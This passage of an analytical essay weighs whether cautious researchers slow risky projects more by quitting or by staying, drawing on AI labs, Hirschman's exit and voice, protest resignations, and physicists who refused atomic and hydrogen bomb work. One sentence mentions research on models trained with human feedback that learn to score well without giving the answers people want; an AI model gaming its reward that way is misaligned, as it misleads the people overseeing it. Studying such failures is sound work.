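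Another contribution on the same side of the exchange suggested that if large numbers of worried researchers had quit years earlier, recent incidents with AI agents would have happened about a year later, but in companies that disclosed less and were less willing to support regulation. This was also a guess, but a year is a long delay by the standards of the earlier estimates. Someone who accepts it and still opposes quitting has to argue that the loss of caution would do more harm than a year's delay would do good.

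An earlier essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, makes the selection argument at greater length. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A government ban slows everyone it covers, whether or not they worry about the risk, while an agreement among companies binds only those worried enough to join. Individual withdrawal removes worried people one at a time and leaves the rest at work. The essay describes nearly all forms of individual withdrawal as highly counterproductive.

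It lists several drawbacks of refusal. Companies that take the risk seriously employ alignment researchers, so if worried people avoid those companies, there will be fewer such jobs. Alignment researchers outside the companies have less computing power and less access to the newest models, and the people who build those models are less likely to read their work. Governments also take warnings more seriously when they come from leading AI researchers. If everyone who worries about AI leaves the field, the remaining experts will tell governments that there is no need for a pause.

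This last argument applies better to people who never join than to people who leave late. A researcher who quits after a distinguished career keeps the reputation that makes a warning credible, while a student who refuses to enter the field never earns one. The essay also does not estimate how much time withdrawal would gain, although its conclusion depends on the gain being small.

A commenter agreed that withdrawal would leave a smaller share of worried staff, but pointed out that the companies would presumably also make less progress. The commenter doubted that alignment research needs the newest models, and thought people should judge their own cases by asking what they are actually working on and whether they are pushing for the changes they joined to make. The commenter also defended withholding some results. If others must find an idea anyway on the way to advanced AI, its discoverer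 can keep quiet until they do. A researcher who does this stays in the job, so the project keeps whatever caution that person brings.

American policy on Vietnam provides evidence of what happens to an organisation after it loses its doubters. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, drew on five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. He wrote that by 1961 the Far East bureau was the department's most rigid regional division, because the anti-communist purges of the 1950s had removed its best experts on China. As the war grew, loyal and energetic "can-do guys" replaced specialists who had become pessimistic. However, purges also frighten those who remain. Officers in Vietnam were less candid about the enemy's strength because they remembered what had happened to colleagues who reported frankly from China. A voluntary resignation need not have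 that effect, so a project may lose less through refusal than this case suggests.

### Whether those who stay can restrain a project

Thomson's account also supports the case against staying. Doubters remained in the government throughout the Vietnam War, but their colleagues made them comfortable and carried on with the escalation, a process he called the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, a senior State Department official, expressed doubts about the war, the others encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Ball could then feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had heard the opposing view.

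Officials also kept quiet to preserve what they called their effectiveness. Someone who objects too often loses influence, so it seems sensible to give way on today's decision and save the objection for a more important one. But the same reasoning applies to the next decision too, and an official who always follows it never objects. Thomson thought this concern for effectiveness also kept people from resigning, because those who left gave up even a small chance of preventing something bad.

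Doubters could even help the policy they doubted. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, who also doubted the war, spent three-quarters of his days on public relations, answering critics' letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Their superiors wanted to keep the critics away from busy policymakers. A company that employs well-known safety researchers may gain respectability in a similar way. *What just happened?* criticises people in AI safety who took a pragmatic approach and, until recently, seldom challenged the companies. But if all of these researchers resigned, a company could still call its ordinary work on making models follow instructions "safety research", and few politicians would know the difference.

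Insiders may still achieve something. Thomson admitted that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. An insider's restraining influence is as hard to observe as the delay a refusal causes.

Safety researchers may also speed up the AI development they hope to restrain. The disputed example is training on human feedback. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, but it also made language models much more useful as products. One participant in the August 2026 exchange argued that it had greatly accelerated the race between companies. The reply was that future alignment methods will likewise make AI more useful, so anyone who avoids all work that improves AI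 will also avoid the work that could make it safe.

If training on human feedback did accelerate the race, the selection view underestimates how much a project slows when its safety researchers leave. Some researchers try to avoid contributing to the race by refusing particular tasks. A participant who worked at OpenAI described a personal pledge not to improve this kind of training, and instead studied how it fails when a model learns to score well without giving the answers people really want.

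### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) considered what customers or members do when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty can make them stay and object.

Hirschman observed that exit can make an organisation less likely to improve, although economists tend to trust it because losing customers gives a firm a reason to improve. When service on Nigeria's railways was poor, the customers who cared most could send their goods by lorry. Losing them did the railway little harm because it had public money to fall back on, and it no longer heard from those who might have complained loudest. Hirschman wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers or most valuable members left. A well-funded laboratory is in much the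 same position when its most worried researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

Managers also learn very little from a silent exit. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, contrasted this with the detailed information that a complaint can provide. Managers who receive a one-line resignation may attribute it to pay or boredom. If dissatisfied customers move back and forth between equally bad firms, each firm gains customers as fast as it loses them, and none may learn that anything is wrong. Researchers who leave one AI company for a rival in protest would have as little effect if the rival's staff were moving the other way.

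Exit can be convenient for those in charge. A study that Hirschman cites found that, in the decade before the First World War, parts of rural Italy with high emigration had less labour militancy and a lower socialist vote than parts with little emigration. The study linked the difference to land tenure, but Hirschman also took it as a sign that emigration had reduced social conflict. An employer may likewise prefer that internal critics leave, provided they leave quietly.

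A public resignation combines exit and voice. The researcher gives up a say inside the project and uses the departure to be heard outside it, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Employers can discourage people from doing both by making it expensive. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, saw the agreement that people leaving OpenAI were expected to sign in 2024. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

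### Why a costly exit persuades

Such penalties can make a warning more credible. Suppose outsiders think that one in five researchers at a company is alarmed. All of the alarmed researchers would sign an open letter, but so would half of the others, perhaps to please friends. A signature then raises the chance that a given researcher is alarmed from 20% to only 33%. If 30% of the alarmed researchers would resign over the issue, but only 1% of the others would, a resignation raises that chance from 20% to 88%.

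Resigning is more convincing than signing a letter in this example because the researcher gives something up. If the people leaving have better-paid jobs waiting, perhaps 15% of the researchers who are not alarmed would also resign with a warning. The chance then falls back to 33%, and the resignation is no more convincing than the letter. Even a resignation that involves a great sacrifice shows only that the researcher is sincere, and a sincere researcher can still be wrong about the danger.

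Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck tried to measure what protest cost senior officials in their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975). They compared people who resigned from high office in the United States and Britain during the twentieth century, counting as protesters those who criticised the government openly around the time they left. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports these results:

| | United States | Britain |
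|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Public protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Resigning in protest was rare in the United States and apparently ruined careers. In Britain it was common and carried no visible penalty, which Weisband and Franck attributed partly to ministers keeping their seats in Parliament after they resign. If a resignation is convincing because of what the person gives up, each British protest should have been weaker evidence of conviction. But a British minister could go on arguing in Parliament afterwards, while an American official usually lost their public platform along with the job.

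Shapiro doubted that the figures could support such conclusions. A protester might not have returned because the government changed, or because they were disillusioned with politics. The American percentage may also rest on very few people, since one protester in 34 would be about 3%. Shapiro also did not think that protesters were necessarily more principled. Many wanted to be president, and some people who resigned quietly did so out of respect for an elected leader's right to decide.

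One case in the review shows that a refusal can fail to stop an act and still have large effects. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, left office rather than do it. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same night. Withdrawing their labour delayed the dismissal by only hours, but Shapiro credits the refusals with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, bringing about the appointment of a new prosecutor and giving the impeachment inquiry its first push.

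Bork also opposed the dismissal and had considered resigning. He stayed because he feared that further departures would cripple the Justice Department. Shapiro thinks that staying took at least as much courage as resigning, and that it was important to the prosecution's success because Bork kept the prosecutor's staff at work and appointed Cox's successor. The resignations were a powerful signal partly because the press was watching and Congress could act on it, an audience that few laboratories have.

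### Where the two views part

On the selection view, the most damaging refusal comes from someone with influence inside the project. Ball's case shows that seniority alone does not give influence. A manager may give way if the threat to leave is believable and losing the objector would cost more than the concession. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) extends Hirschman's framework into a general model of political situations, and the same kind of reasoning applies to a laboratory. Suppose a month of extra tests would cost a company $50 million, and losing one researcher would cost it $10 million. The company can ignore one researcher's threat to resign, but if six such researchers make a believable threat together, it should agree to the tests. The possibility of exit strengthens the researchers' voice, but they lose that influence once they resign.

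Supporters of the signal view care more about whether anyone outside will listen. In the August 2026 exchange, one of them objected to comparing a researcher who stays with one who quits and does nothing, because the one who quits could spend the same effort campaigning from outside. This participant thought Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and became a public critic, had done more good that way than he could have by staying. This is an opinion about a single case, and many researchers who quit don't get the attention he did.

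An insider can object every year but can normally resign from a project only once. Suppose an insider has a 2% chance each year of winning a one-month delay for more tests. Over five years, that gives an expected delay of about three days. To match it, a public resignation would need roughly a one in forty chance of bringing in the 60-day waiting rule, which has an estimated delay of 126 days. The three-day figure is too high if rivals are close behind, because a month's pause at one company then delays the technology by much less than a month. It also leaves out any benefit from tests that make the technology safer without delaying it.

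Threats to resign can be repeated, but they lose force if they are never carried out. Harold Ickes left President Truman's cabinet in protest in 1946. Shapiro cites Truman's account that Ickes had been notorious for "resigning" from Roosevelt's cabinet whenever he did not get his way. Truman had a motive to belittle the protest, but if his account is accurate, Roosevelt would have had little reason to take the threats seriously.

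When members of a group leave one after another, the selection effect grows with each departure, while the news value of each may shrink. According to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by August 2024. If their departures changed nothing outside the company, they would be strong evidence for the selection view.

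### What the historical record could show

If the selection view is right, a project that loses its cautious people should stay on schedule but take more risks. There should be fewer objections in the minutes, more tests shortened or dropped, and replacements who are keener than the people who left. In projects where the doubters stayed, they should have changed some decisions. If the records show only that they objected and were overruled, their leaving would have removed little restraint.

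The signal view predicts that colleagues will follow the refuser out or start to object themselves, and that officials will cite the refusal when they cut funding or write new rules. It also predicts that public refusals will have these effects far more often than silent ones. The effects may come long after the departure. Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project quietly and became known as a campaigner against nuclear weapons only later, so an assessment of his case has to separate his influence on opinion from the effect of his leaving.

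The timing of a resignation can mislead about its effects. People often resign because a project has already become less careful, so a decline in caution after they leave may have the same cause as their departure. A government that acts after a famous resignation may be responding to the accident or breakthrough that prompted the resignation. It would be harder to find another explanation if a safeguard survived until its main defender left, or if an official changed position after speaking to someone who had resigned.

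## Physicists who stayed out of the atomic bomb projects, 1939 to 1945

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, employed about 130,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. Most of them built or ran the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. A few thousand worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. Only a handful of physicists are known to have refused to join, or to have left, on grounds of conscience, but several of them were among the best in the world. If losing rare skill delays a weapon, their refusals should have had some detectable effect on the project's schedule.

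### Meitner, Rasetti and Born

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist, fled from Berlin to Sweden in 1938. She and her nephew Otto Frisch explained how a uranium nucleus can split in two, the process that powers an atomic bomb. During the war, the British invited her to join the physicists they were sending to the American project, but she refused. *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) quotes her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime, who attributed the refusal to deep revulsion and quoted Meitner as saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb." Meitner had worked as an X-ray technician for the armed forces in the First World War and had seen what weapons did to people.

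The British group left for America without Meitner in late 1943. It included Frisch, who had concluded in 1940 with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee in Britain, that a bomb was feasible. By then, the project's scientists understood fission well enough that factories were being built. The project could still have used an experimenter as good as Meitner, but she would have been one among hundreds, and the accounts of her refusal don't mention any task that had to wait for her.

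Franco Rasetti was Enrico Fermi's main experimental partner in Rome, where their group discovered in 1934 that slowing neutrons makes them far better at causing nuclear reactions. In 1939 he moved to Laval University in Quebec. According to *Franco Rasetti. Lo scienziato che disse no alla bomba*, a 2023 biography by Saverio Braccini, Olga Bobrowska-Braccini and Danielle Ouellet, Fermi already knew that his friend would refuse to work on an atomic weapon.

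Franco Rasetti turned down an offer from a laboratory that the British had set up in Montreal to produce material for a bomb, though not to build the bomb itself. He objected to using science for destruction. He also liked to work alone and disliked large, controlled projects (Battimelli, 2002, *Franco Rasetti*), so he might have turned down a big civilian laboratory too.

Accounts of the offer differ. Battimelli dates it to early 1943. Braccini, in uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, dates it to September 1942 and describes a long argument that Rasetti ended with a final no. But in Goodstein's *Interview with Franco Rasetti* (2002), Rasetti remembered no pressure. He recalled that the group asked, he said no, "and that was that". If his memory was right, the laboratory probably did not think it depended on him. It already employed experienced nuclear physicists, and Bruno Pontecorvo,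 who had trained in the same Rome group and then worked as Rasetti's assistant at Laval, also joined. Rasetti did not describe Pontecorvo as his replacement.

Rasetti's refusal also came too late to withhold his most useful work, since anyone could already read the 1934 results. He later said that it would have been better never to have started those experiments, but that "it is impossible to stop the research".

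Max Born, a German physicist in exile in Edinburgh, refused bomb work as well and advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to do the same. Fuchs joined the British team anyway and spied for the Soviet Union. If Born had persuaded him, Fuchs's refusal might have delayed the Soviet bomb more than the American one. Even that delay might have been short if Khariton was right that the stolen information helped little.

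### Rabi's partial refusal

Isidor Rabi turned down a senior job on the atomic bomb but still helped with the project, and conscience was only part of his reason for refusing the job. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked him to be associate director. Rabi already held that rank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's radar laboratory and thought radar mattered more to the war. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) quotes his explanation: "We could lose it with insufficient radar." Rabi's wife also did not want to move, and he had strongly opposed bombing since seeing pictures of a Japanese attack on a suburb of Shanghai. But he admitted that he minded the bombing of Germans less, and he later accepted the atomic bombing of Japan as a way to end the war quickly.

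Rabi did not become a full-time manager at Los Alamos, but he did advise the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, he made occasional working visits and attended the first test. Oppenheimer also recruited other people from the radar laboratory, including Robert Bacher, who had earlier reported that many of his colleagues thought it crazy to take people off radar for "this fool's project". Lamperti argues that moving them must have lengthened the war against Germany to some extent, though he doesn't estimate by how much. If he is right, any assessment of a delay to the bomb would have to include the faster progress on radar.

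### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because he no longer accepted the reason for building the bomb. A Polish physicist, he came to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick. Earlier that year he had realised that fission might make a bomb possible. He tried to forget the idea because he thought scientists should not make such weapons, but he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said that the invasion of Poland made him decide to work on a bomb. He believed that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one, so Hitler's enemies needed one too.

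*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes how he stopped accepting this reasoning. In March 1944 he was living with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, came to dinner. Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that this aim betrayed an ally.

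The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat also saw how long the bomb was taking the Americans, and concluded that the Germans were unlikely to finish first and that the war in Europe would probably end before the bomb was ready. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

Chadwick took the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick file of evidence that Rotblat was a spy. Rotblat supposedly planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had met someone in Santa Fe without permission from security staff, but the agents had invented conversations on specific dates, which he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why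 he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. According to an obituary note in The New York Review of Books, security officials also threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues the real reason. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat wrote this account forty years later, and historians have qualified it. He stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark, and told the writer of the obituary note that the news about Germany made him leave. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer has also argued that he was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In December 1944, Britain and America quarrelled over secrecy because French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, a known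 communist. Chadwick therefore had reason to remove anyone who was not British from his team, to avoid more trouble.

Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, the biographer Brown (2025) quotes Chadwick as writing that Rotblat had more experience with the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, than anyone then in England. Brown calls Rotblat's departure far more complicated than Rotblat's own account of it but "no less noble". Rotblat's conscience may have been reason enough for him to go. But if Chadwick would soon have sent him home anyway, the refusal only made Los Alamos lose him a little earlier.

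The loss was small in either case. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin that his main task was to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission. According to Lamperti, Rotblat left Los Alamos on 8 December 1944, 220 days before the first test on 16 July 1945. If he did 0.1% of the laboratory's useful work, nobody replaced him, and progress responded to labour as in the earlier worked example, his absence would have delayed the test by less than three hours.

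The test missed its original target date of 4 July, but according to the laboratory's own history, the cause was late deliveries of moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that had to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. Rotblat told Sherwin that the lenses were the main problem and that they were outside his field.

Rotblat still did some nuclear work after he left the Manhattan Project. He rebuilt the Liverpool department, and for some years he taught physicists who he knew would go on to the British atomic programme. Britain's programme may therefore have gained from his departure.

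### Why the others stayed

Many scientists had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and he wondered why they stayed when it no longer applied. Most often, they told him they were curious whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

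His account of the majority is one man's impression, and he could not discuss his decision with colleagues once he had made it. But other people's memories support parts of it. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), the physicist Richard Feynman said late in life that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, recalled that "nobody slowed up a bit" after Germany surrendered in May 1945. He wrote that he had never thought of leaving, and that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to go.

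One physicist, Rotblat, had left Wilson's own cyclotron group. Wilson did not know why, because Rotblat had been ordered to keep quiet about his reasons. If a resignation sways colleagues by showing them that leaving is possible, Rotblat's could not have swayed them.

The scientists who stayed on the project raised objections. Wilson organised meetings at Los Alamos about what the bomb would mean for the world. Oppenheimer attended and persuaded him that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat. He argued that people had to see the weapon's power before they would control it. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

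This evidence only weakly supports the view that cautious people do more good by staying. Those who stayed were heard but changed little, so Rotblat's departure probably did little to weaken restraint on the project. Groves recorded in March 1945 that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. As early as May 1943, officials had discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet, so the race with Germany, which had led many of the scientists to join, was never their employers' only purpose.

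### Whether German physicists held back

Germany began its own uranium research in 1939 but never came close to building a bomb. In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), the journalist Robert Jungk suggested that German physicists had followed their consciences and tried to prevent one, while their colleagues in the democracies went ahead. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, deliberately killed it by stressing the difficulties to officials. If Powers is right, Heisenberg's refusal was the most effective of the war, though only a small circle knew of it.

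Powers had some evidence from the time. In April 1941 a refugee brought the United States a message from Fritz Houtermans, a physicist in Berlin, who said that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later recalled offering the physicists support in 1942 and being surprised at how little they asked for. But physicists who doubted a bomb could be ready in time also had good reason to ask for little, since failing to deliver a weapon they had promised Hitler's government would have been dangerous.

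Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and later suggested that he had wanted to discuss whether physicists should work on atomic weapons at all. Bohr remembered the meeting very differently. In letters he drafted but never sent, which his family released in 2002, he wrote that Heisenberg had given him the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop them.

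Better evidence comes from recordings made at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where British intelligence held ten German scientists from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. Heisenberg had laughed at the idea that the British might be listening, so the men were probably speaking freely. On 6 August they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and Heisenberg at first did not believe it. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist close to him, then suggested that the German physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, replied that he did not believe that. Erich Bagge, another physicist, thought it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them.

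Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. That sounds more like fear of a huge commitment than sabotage. A few of them may have been privately relieved to fail, but the argument among them makes it very hard to believe they had agreed to hold back.

The recordings also bear on whether Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb. That night he told Hahn that it would take about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. A week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a much better estimate. Powers took the quick correction as a sign that Heisenberg had already known the answer. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who annotated the transcripts in *Hitler's Uranium Club* (1996), thought the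 mistakes Heisenberg still made showed that he was working the problem out properly for the first time. Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), argued that Heisenberg had made the error early in the war, had therefore believed a bomb to be out of reach, and later presented his mistake as a moral choice.

In Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, a veteran of the Allied bomb work likewise blamed the German failure on wrong calculations and faulty experiments. In 1941, one experiment suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, while physicists in America were keeping their own, more accurate measurement secret. But error cannot be the whole explanation, because a German army report of February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need only 10 to 100 kilograms of fissile material.

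In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker put more weight on the army's priorities. In the winter of 1941–42, army officials asked whether nuclear weapons could affect the outcome of the war. They were told that the weapons would take several years, which was roughly what the Americans expected too. The army decided this was too long and gave up control of the project. Research continued on a laboratory scale, while the United States went on to build factories.

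Germany spent about a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost. Allied sabotage and bombing cut off its heavy water, the alternative to graphite, and its government had already driven many Jewish physicists abroad. Even if every remaining German physicist had been eager to build a bomb, the army would have thought it too slow, and any large factory would have been a target for Allied bombers. Low priority and lack of resources are enough to explain why Germany had no bomb by May 1945. Error probably made the prospects look worse. Some physicists may have been unwilling to build a bomb, but their refusal isn't needed to explain the result. Jungk conceded in 1990, in a foreword to the German edition of Walker's book, that he had helped to spread a myth.

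### Delay by 1945 and influence afterwards

No one has traced a delay to any of the known refusals. This does not prove that the refusers were easy to replace, because nobody seems to have looked for a substitute for Meitner, and Rabi's advice remained available. But a project with hundreds of scientists could lose a few without stopping, especially when progress depended mainly on factories and explosive lenses.

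A longer delay might have changed how the war ended. The United States dropped its bombs on 6 and 9 August 1945. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before 1 November without them, though Byers notes that historians still dispute this. Refusals would have had to delay the bomb by 87 days to put off its first use until 1 November. Under the earlier assumption about labour and progress, Los Alamos would have had to lose more than half of its useful labour when Rotblat left in December 1944, with no replacements. Rotblat's account of his colleagues suggests that far fewer were willing to leave.

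Rotblat's influence came later. The destruction of Hiroshima led him to campaign against nuclear weapons and eventually to move into medical physics. He helped to found the British Atomic Scientists' Association and organised a travelling exhibition on atomic energy. His explanation of the hydrogen bomb on BBC television in 1954 impressed the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In 1955 he signed the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Russell issued with Albert Einstein. He became a leading figure in the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Lamperti believes that the meetings contributed to arms control, although their effect is hard to separate from other influences on governments.

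Little of this can be credited to Rotblat's resignation as a public example, because the public apparently did not know his real reason for leaving until the 1985 essay. For forty years his authority came from his knowledge of nuclear physics and his campaigning. Leaving Los Alamos may have strengthened his own commitment, but some of the former colleagues who campaigned with him through Pugwash had stayed on the Manhattan Project.

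## Refusals in the hydrogen bomb and later national weapons programmes

American physicists were arguing over the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one, whereas hardly any scientist on the Manhattan Project had questioned the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the hydrogen bomb argument through letters, minutes and FBI files. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and needs an atomic bomb to start the fusion. Physicists expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Several of the best physicists refused to work on it, and its supporters later accused opponents of delaying the American bomb by years.

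### From the advisers' report to the first test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1942, called for an all-out effort to build it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons laboratories, put the idea to its scientific advisory committee under Robert Oppenheimer. On 30 October, all eight members present advised against a crash programme. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted renunciation to depend on the Soviet response.

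York notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers estimated a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. President Truman rejected their advice on 31 January 1950.

The work went badly for a year, until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it burns. They issued their first report on it on 9 March 1951. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision but less than 20 months after the report.

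### Teller's search for physicists

In March 1950 Teller published "Back to the Laboratories", an appeal to his colleagues. He particularly wanted Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe had already written to Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". Bethe refused to discuss it, though he might reconsider if war broke out.

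Bradbury had trouble recruiting others too. He reported that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'", and that Julian Schwinger at Harvard would not come as things stood. Universities were also reluctant to release their best people. When Teller toured campuses that spring, the coldness of younger physicists shocked him. According to *Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick, 1998), many were put off by the secrecy, loyalty checks and FBI attention, and some objected to the weapon itself. Only those who objected to the weapon were refusing on grounds of conscience or danger, and nobody counted how many there were.

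Oppenheimer affected the recruitment of others, though he was not a recruit himself. Bradbury complained that Oppenheimer had so far been "neutral" and wanted him to help interview young theorists at Princeton. Teller thought that Oppenheimer's standing gave his informal conversations with colleagues great influence, for or against the project. If they were right, his known opposition kept other people from working on it.

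It is less clear how short of people Los Alamos was. In the summer of 1950 Teller and John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined him, reported that "the shortage of the right men" was holding up the theory, and claimed that the number of theoretical physicists had fallen. But according to Bradbury's count, which Bethe gives in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, the theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950.

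Teller cared more about who the recruits were than how many there were. He said that a dozen good people could be worth as much as the rest of the 400 the laboratory planned to hire. Bradbury agreed that he could use "a Bethe or two", but said such people did not come by the dozen. Wheeler set up a group in Princeton so that theorists would not have to move to New Mexico. He told Feynman in March 1951 that the shortage was "terrifying", but Feynman, who was planning a year in Brazil, still declined to join.

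Bethe's refusal lasted only a few months. The Korean War began in June 1950, and that summer he and other holdouts agreed to consult on the project. He hoped to prove that a hydrogen bomb could not be made, which would have protected both the United States and the Soviet Union. The Teller-Ulam design ended that hope. He then worked on the bomb in earnest, because he thought that once the United States had entered the race, it had to win. He was at Los Alamos in early 1952 when the designers ran into serious difficulties.

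### What the 1954 hearing concluded

In 1954 a three-man board held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Teller testified that if Oppenheimer had given the hydrogen bomb his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and the United States would have had the weapon "just about 4 years earlier". Bethe told the board he did not think there had been any delay, because there was no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950 (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

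Two of the three members partly agreed with Teller. Time's *The Atom* quotes their finding that opposition by Oppenheimer and others "did delay the initiation of concerted effort" towards the weapon. They accepted that he had not declined to cooperate after Truman's decision. But he had not made it known that he had dropped his objections, and they concluded that his attitude "undoubtedly had an adverse effect on recruitment". They thought the project would have gone ahead with "considerably more vigor" if he had supported it enthusiastically. The third member, Ward Evans, wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb" and that nothing in the testimony showed he had.

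The majority's finding is narrower than Teller's claim. It concerns when the concerted effort began, and the majority did not estimate the delay in months. Only three months passed between the advisers' report and Truman's decision, and theoretical work at Los Alamos continued throughout. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) later withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance but said it had attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate.

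### What the project was waiting for

Bethe argued that the hydrogen bomb needed a workable idea, a large team of competent people, efficient atomic bombs and fast computers. He wrote this history in 1954, when he was somewhat angry about Oppenheimer's treatment. He had refused the work himself, which gave him a reason to believe that refusals had done no harm. But he had made much the same argument in a 1952 internal paper for the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, before the first hydrogen bomb test and Oppenheimer's security hearing (Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*).

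The design Teller was promoting in 1949 did not work. Ulam checked it in 1950 with one assistant and found that it would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated. He and Fermi then calculated that the fusion reaction would probably die out even if it could be started. Making tritium in reactors also meant making less material for atomic bombs. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs. The Teller-Ulam design avoided this problem. A larger staff might have discovered sooner that the old design was hopeless, but that alone would not have given them a better one.

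Computers were another constraint. Los Alamos had planned a full calculation of the old design by September 1948 and had finished the mathematics by the end of 1949, but no adequate machine was available until mid-1952. By then, the best machines were running calculations for the new design, completing in days what would have taken months on the laboratory's 1947 equipment. According to Bethe, the laboratory also did not understand atomic bombs well enough to adapt one as a trigger until 1950 or 1951.

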